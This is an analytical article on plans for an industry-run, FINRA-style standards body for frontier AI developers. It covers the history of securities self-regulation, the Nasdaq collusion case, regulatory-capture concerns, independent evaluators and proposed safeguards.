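At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and Trump's AI task force set deadlines of 31 December for hiring auditors and 31 January for having minimum internal standards. Reuters reported that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance. They must also announce by the end of December how they will monitor models in "critical areas", a term that they and the government have not yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

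A company that misses these dates faces no penalty, and its own directors judge whether it has complied. Anthropic and OpenAI had let outside evaluators in before the signatories set the deadline for hiring auditors, so that promise may require little new from them, though it could change more at the other signatories. Several large technology companies have promised nothing. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, for example, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, the Hindustan Times reported.

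The government could still put pressure on the signatories. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he didn't say what powers it would have. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation makes the White House less convincing as an impartial overseer, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI received favours.

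The plan for a standards body began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis. He proposed a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for American brokers. The federal government would oversee it, and the industry would provide most of its money. Developers would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, these models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Less advanced models would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

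The idea won support from competitors and officials. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and by late September the three companies were going ahead without the government. Stan reported that they tentatively call their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies have not said how the body would enforce any of this.

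The companies therefore wanted a supervisor at first. When they failed to get one, they decided that a body without a supervisor was better than nothing. Whether they were right depends on how much of FINRA's strength comes from the government.

### How FINRA works

A firm that wants to trade securities for the American public has to join FINRA, whose more than 3,200 member firms pay fees that fund its budget of about $1.3 billion. FINRA writes rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and the treatment of customers, then inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine, suspend or permanently bar a firm. A firm that leaves FINRA has to stop trading for the public, unlike a chemical company, which could resign from its association and stay in business.

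The SEC supervises FINRA's rulemaking and discipline. Thomas explains that FINRA's minor rule changes take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Bigger changes need the SEC's approval after public comment, a process that often takes a few months. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's predecessors were much weaker. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, recounts that in 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. It later extended this approach to shares traded outside the exchanges, which led to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. In 1975, after self-regulation had repeatedly fallen short, Congress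 gave the SEC much more power over the industry's rules and disciplinary decisions. Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

Supporters of the AI plan can take some comfort from this history, because a voluntary body can grow into a stronger one, but the change took about half a century and required action by Congress.

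### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

Even compulsory membership and a federal supervisor did not make the NASD a reliable regulator. In the early 1990s it owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. The spread, which is the gap between the price at which a dealer will buy a share and the higher price at which it will sell, is income for the dealer and a cost to the customer. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, so competition should have pushed the spread on popular shares down towards one eighth, or 12.5 cents.

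*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. If all dealers quote only in quarters, the spread can't fall below 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them would then lose at least $250 to the spread instead of $125. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading volume or other ordinary influences on spreads, and they asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

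Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the second day, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began to use odd eighths, and average spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. Nasdaq's defenders argued that traders everywhere like round numbers, but a natural preference would hardly have disappeared overnight.

In July 1996 the Justice Department settled an antitrust case against 24 dealers, who admitted nothing but agreed to record and monitor some of their traders' telephone calls. That August the SEC reported that dealers had followed a shared pricing convention and harassed those who broke it, and that the NASD had seen warning signs by 1990 without investigating properly. An NASD rule, supposedly meant to protect investors, had made things worse by tying the widest spread a dealer could quote to the narrowest spreads of its competitors. A dealer that offered customers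 a better price could therefore force its competitors to narrow their spreads too, which gave them a reason to pressure it.

The case closely fits the economic models of self-policing, in which an SRO investigates too little because its members earn more that way. The reforms tried to weaken the dealers' influence. The NASD separated its regulatory arm from the market, gave at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry, and agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The SEC also changed the trading rules so that customers' orders could compete with dealers' quotes. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

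Critics still think FINRA is too lenient. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, called its fines too low and said some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms as "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. A consulting firm thought at least 13 deserved the label, but it advises law firms that work on securities cases, so it may be inclined to find fault. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he ran enforcement.

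The Nasdaq scandal should worry anyone who hopes to copy FINRA for AI. Two economists could expose the dealers because outsiders had access to records of their quotes. AI companies' safety tests mostly happen in private, so an AI standards body could go easy on its members for much longer without being found out.

### The planned authority beside its model

The plan is at an early stage, so some of the gaps below may close before the authority opens. But it currently lacks the government role that both FINRA and Hassabis's proposal include.

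| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The planned authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every firm that trades securities for the public | Volunteers at first, then every developer of frontier models sold in the US | Three founders, with no reported power to compel others |
| Government's role | The SEC reviews rules and can change them | Federal oversight | None |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | No details reported |
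| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bars | Once testing is compulsory, a model that fails can't be deployed in the US | No details reported |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not described | No details reported |

Without a statute, the authority can't fine a developer that refuses to join. It could publish a bad result or withhold its approval, but that would matter only if customers, insurers or the government refused to do business with unapproved companies. Thomas notes that Congress gave FINRA a legal basis for coordinating competitors. The AI authority's founders would have to set joint standards without that protection from antitrust law.

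The small number of companies also matters. No single firm can easily dominate a body with more than 3,200 members, but a handful of AI developers could easily agree in private on what to leave out of a standard. Thomas replies that a few companies are easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom Bernie Madoff hid his fraud for years. Both points are right, but Thomas's depends on having someone outside the body to monitor its members.

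Supporters of a mandatory system disagree over whether the government should judge models itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that Amodei wants an agency that can block releases from its first day, like the one that certifies aircraft, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary testing by an industry body. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a clear and precise plan for making the system mandatory, which the three founders have not published.

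### Would strict rules protect the largest companies?

Trump's adviser David Sacks, who often criticises Anthropic, accused the company in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Such critics suspect that companies describe AI as dangerous to get rules that only they can afford to follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that testing and compliance cost a lot whatever a company's size, so Anthropic can pay for them and a ten-person start-up can't. The start-up's customers would then have to buy from a company like Anthropic.

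AI companies make the charge as well. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quoted his view that everyone agrees guardrails are needed and the dispute is over who writes them. Cohere has an interest too, since it competes with these companies, but it has good reason to object when its competitors are about to write its safety standards.

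Size thresholds answer much of the argument about start-ups. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. They would cover a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would exempt a ten-person start-up.

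Even with thresholds, larger companies keep some advantage. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 4 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent. That difference probably wouldn't decide which companies survive. Thomas argues that advanced models already require billions of dollars in computing power, so compliance adds little to the cost of competing at the frontier.

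What a rule requires can exclude a rival more effectively than the cost of complying with it. One example is a duty to withdraw a model if someone discovers a serious danger after its release. A company that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off the same day, but one that has let customers download it can't withdraw those copies, however much it spends. The duty addresses a real hazard, but it would also remove some of the cheapest competition that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic face. Steel companies had a similar mix of genuine safety concerns and commercial interest when they opposed plastic conduit.

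A fair standard would control the same danger another way, such as by requiring stricter tests before anyone can download the model. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests that the government pay for the tests and keep a register of downloadable models that have passed. That would protect the public without making small companies pay. If the founders opposed such an option without a good technical reason, the charge of capture would become much more convincing.

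The founders would also accept burdens themselves. Under Anthropic's June proposal, companies above the threshold would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei went further and called for a compulsory wait before companies use new models to build their successors. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

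The essay proposes that companies stay liable for negligence even when they comply with the law, which is better evidence of good faith than its general support for regulation. A company that wanted a law mainly to protect itself would be more likely to ask for immunity in return for compliance. Continued liability would probably cost the largest developers more than it would cost a small rival, because they have the most customers and the most money to lose.

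Public essays commit a company to less than the wording of a bill does. A company can call for strict rules in general and ask legislators for lenient ones in private.

### What Anthropic's leaked bill suggests

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

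The word "imminent" could make a large difference. Suppose tests show that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone who plans to do so. The risk may be intolerable, but officials would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was about to happen. In June Anthropic had instead proposed letting an agency block or withdraw models whose risk was unacceptable. An agency with that power could act on the test results alone.

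The criticisms don't fit the charge that Anthropic wants to burden small rivals, because unlicensed evaluators and a regulator that has to go to court would make the law easier on every developer it covers, including the largest. The criticisms fit better with an attempt to forestall a stricter law. But a law could both burden small rivals and forestall stricter rules if it required expensive reports and gave officials little power to act on them. Large companies could afford the reports and would rarely have to stop anything they were doing.

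Six weeks later, Amodei's second essay outlined a law that was stricter on all three points. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that outside testers would need a licence and that officials could block a model through a defined administrative process. Amodei also wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" for the states.

Anthropic may have drafted the bill as a compromise that a Republican Congress might pass, or criticism may have changed its position. The company may also ask for more in public than in private. The next version of the bill should help settle this. If it contains the licensing and the power to block that the essay describes, Anthropic will have asked legislators for restraints that its leaked draft avoided.

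The episode also shows why outsiders need to see how companies try to influence rules. Thomas defends a supervised SRO partly because it would replace private lobbying with a formal process open to public comment. That advantage would disappear if the three companies wrote the authority's standards in private and then announced them.

### Who checks the companies

Good standards would still need someone to check whether companies follow them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

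OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This improves on the evidence researchers had for judging earlier promises, which came mostly from documents the companies chose to publish. An evaluator inside the company might notice that staff are ignoring alarms or that a test never took place. But Mowshowitz doubts that companies have given evaluators an employee's full access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. The comparison with bank examiners is also too generous, because a bank examiner works for a government agency with the legal right to be there, while METR works inside Anthropic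 under an arrangement Anthropic chose to make.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report that explained exactly how to steal a model would do more harm than good. But a company could redact the most important finding, or delay a warning until customers were already using the model. Evaluators could reduce both risks by stating how much the company had removed, whether the removals changed their conclusions, and how long it had asked them to wait. They could also give the complete report to a government agency. American nuclear operators keep their inspectors' reports from the public, but the federal regulator can read them.

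Critics also question whether the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative points out that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. METR claims to take no money from AI companies. The connection doesn't show that METR has been lenient, but it is awkward because METR also works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. OpenAI's staff may reasonably want to know who sees what METR learns.

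A larger conflict may come from money. According to the same article, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that pay their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing customers to a more generous one. The accord creates a similar incentive, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

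The planned authority could reduce this problem or make it worse. If it certified only auditors who did rigorous work, companies could no longer shop for a lenient one. But if the three founders controlled certification, they would choose who may audit them and their competitors. An auditor that had criticised OpenAI might fear losing its certificate. A draft House bill from June 2026 would avoid this by having a government centre license the auditors, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Those auditors would also have to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, not only whether it had followed its own policy. But the bill would not require companies to act on the auditors' advice.

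### How to make capture harder

On FINRA's board, the ten industry governors cannot win a majority without the votes of two of the 12 public governors. Thomas proposes a similar balance for AI and wants developers to elect the industry's governors together, so that no company has a seat of its own. This would make it harder for a founder to push through a rule that mainly hurts one competitor. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a public majority can weaken as its members acquire ties to the industry, so the body would also need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

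The companies should not decide which developers the rules cover. They could set the threshold low enough to burden newcomers or high enough to exempt some of their own models. Thomas would give this decision to a government supervisor and let the supervisor replace measures of computing power with tests of what models can do.

Keeping the companies from controlling the money is harder. Thomas would charge companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers, and would have Congress set a minimum so that nobody could underfund the body. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and allow no industry money for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment instead. They would also have to promise money and access to their models together, for several years at a time, so that a company could not quietly withdraw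 either after a bad report.

A supervisor also has to give the body a reason to act. In Thomas's design, the government could ask for a rule on a particular danger by a certain date and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. It could also punish a developer directly if the body failed to. Economic models of self-regulation predict that a self-regulatory organization will police its members more strictly under such a threat. The supervisor might become too friendly to the industry, or too political, since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas would therefore protect the board's members from dismissal by the government and let courts review what the supervisor does.

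Frazier thinks it would be a mistake to let one private body write the rules, investigate violations, judge cases and impose penalties. He would have separate expert groups, each under a different federal agency, test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would leave decisions to block a model to the government. This arrangement would also reduce the legal risk, since a federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The groups might compete by being lenient, so Frazier would set a minimum standard for all of them.

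Standards can also weaken gradually, as AI companies' own safety frameworks have. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that federal standards never fall below a level already set. This rule would stop companies from weakening a promise when it became inconvenient, but it could also preserve a useless requirement that keeps out competitors. The Washington Examiner's article on FINRA suggests a partial remedy. A compulsory system would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, and the body would first have to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel.

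Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could adopt some of these protections without waiting for Congress. They could give outsiders a majority on the board, publish the authority's test methods and the reasons for its decisions, and bar companies' employees from ruling on a competitor's model. A developer that lost a case could appeal to people with no stake in the result, which neither Hydrolevel nor the comic-book publishers could do.

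The founders of an AI standards body can't make membership compulsory or give the body legal power to stop a release. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the government could buy AI only from developers that meet standards it has approved. A developer that didn't meet them would lose government contracts but could still sell to everyone else, so this would be a much weaker penalty than FINRA's power to put a broker out of business.
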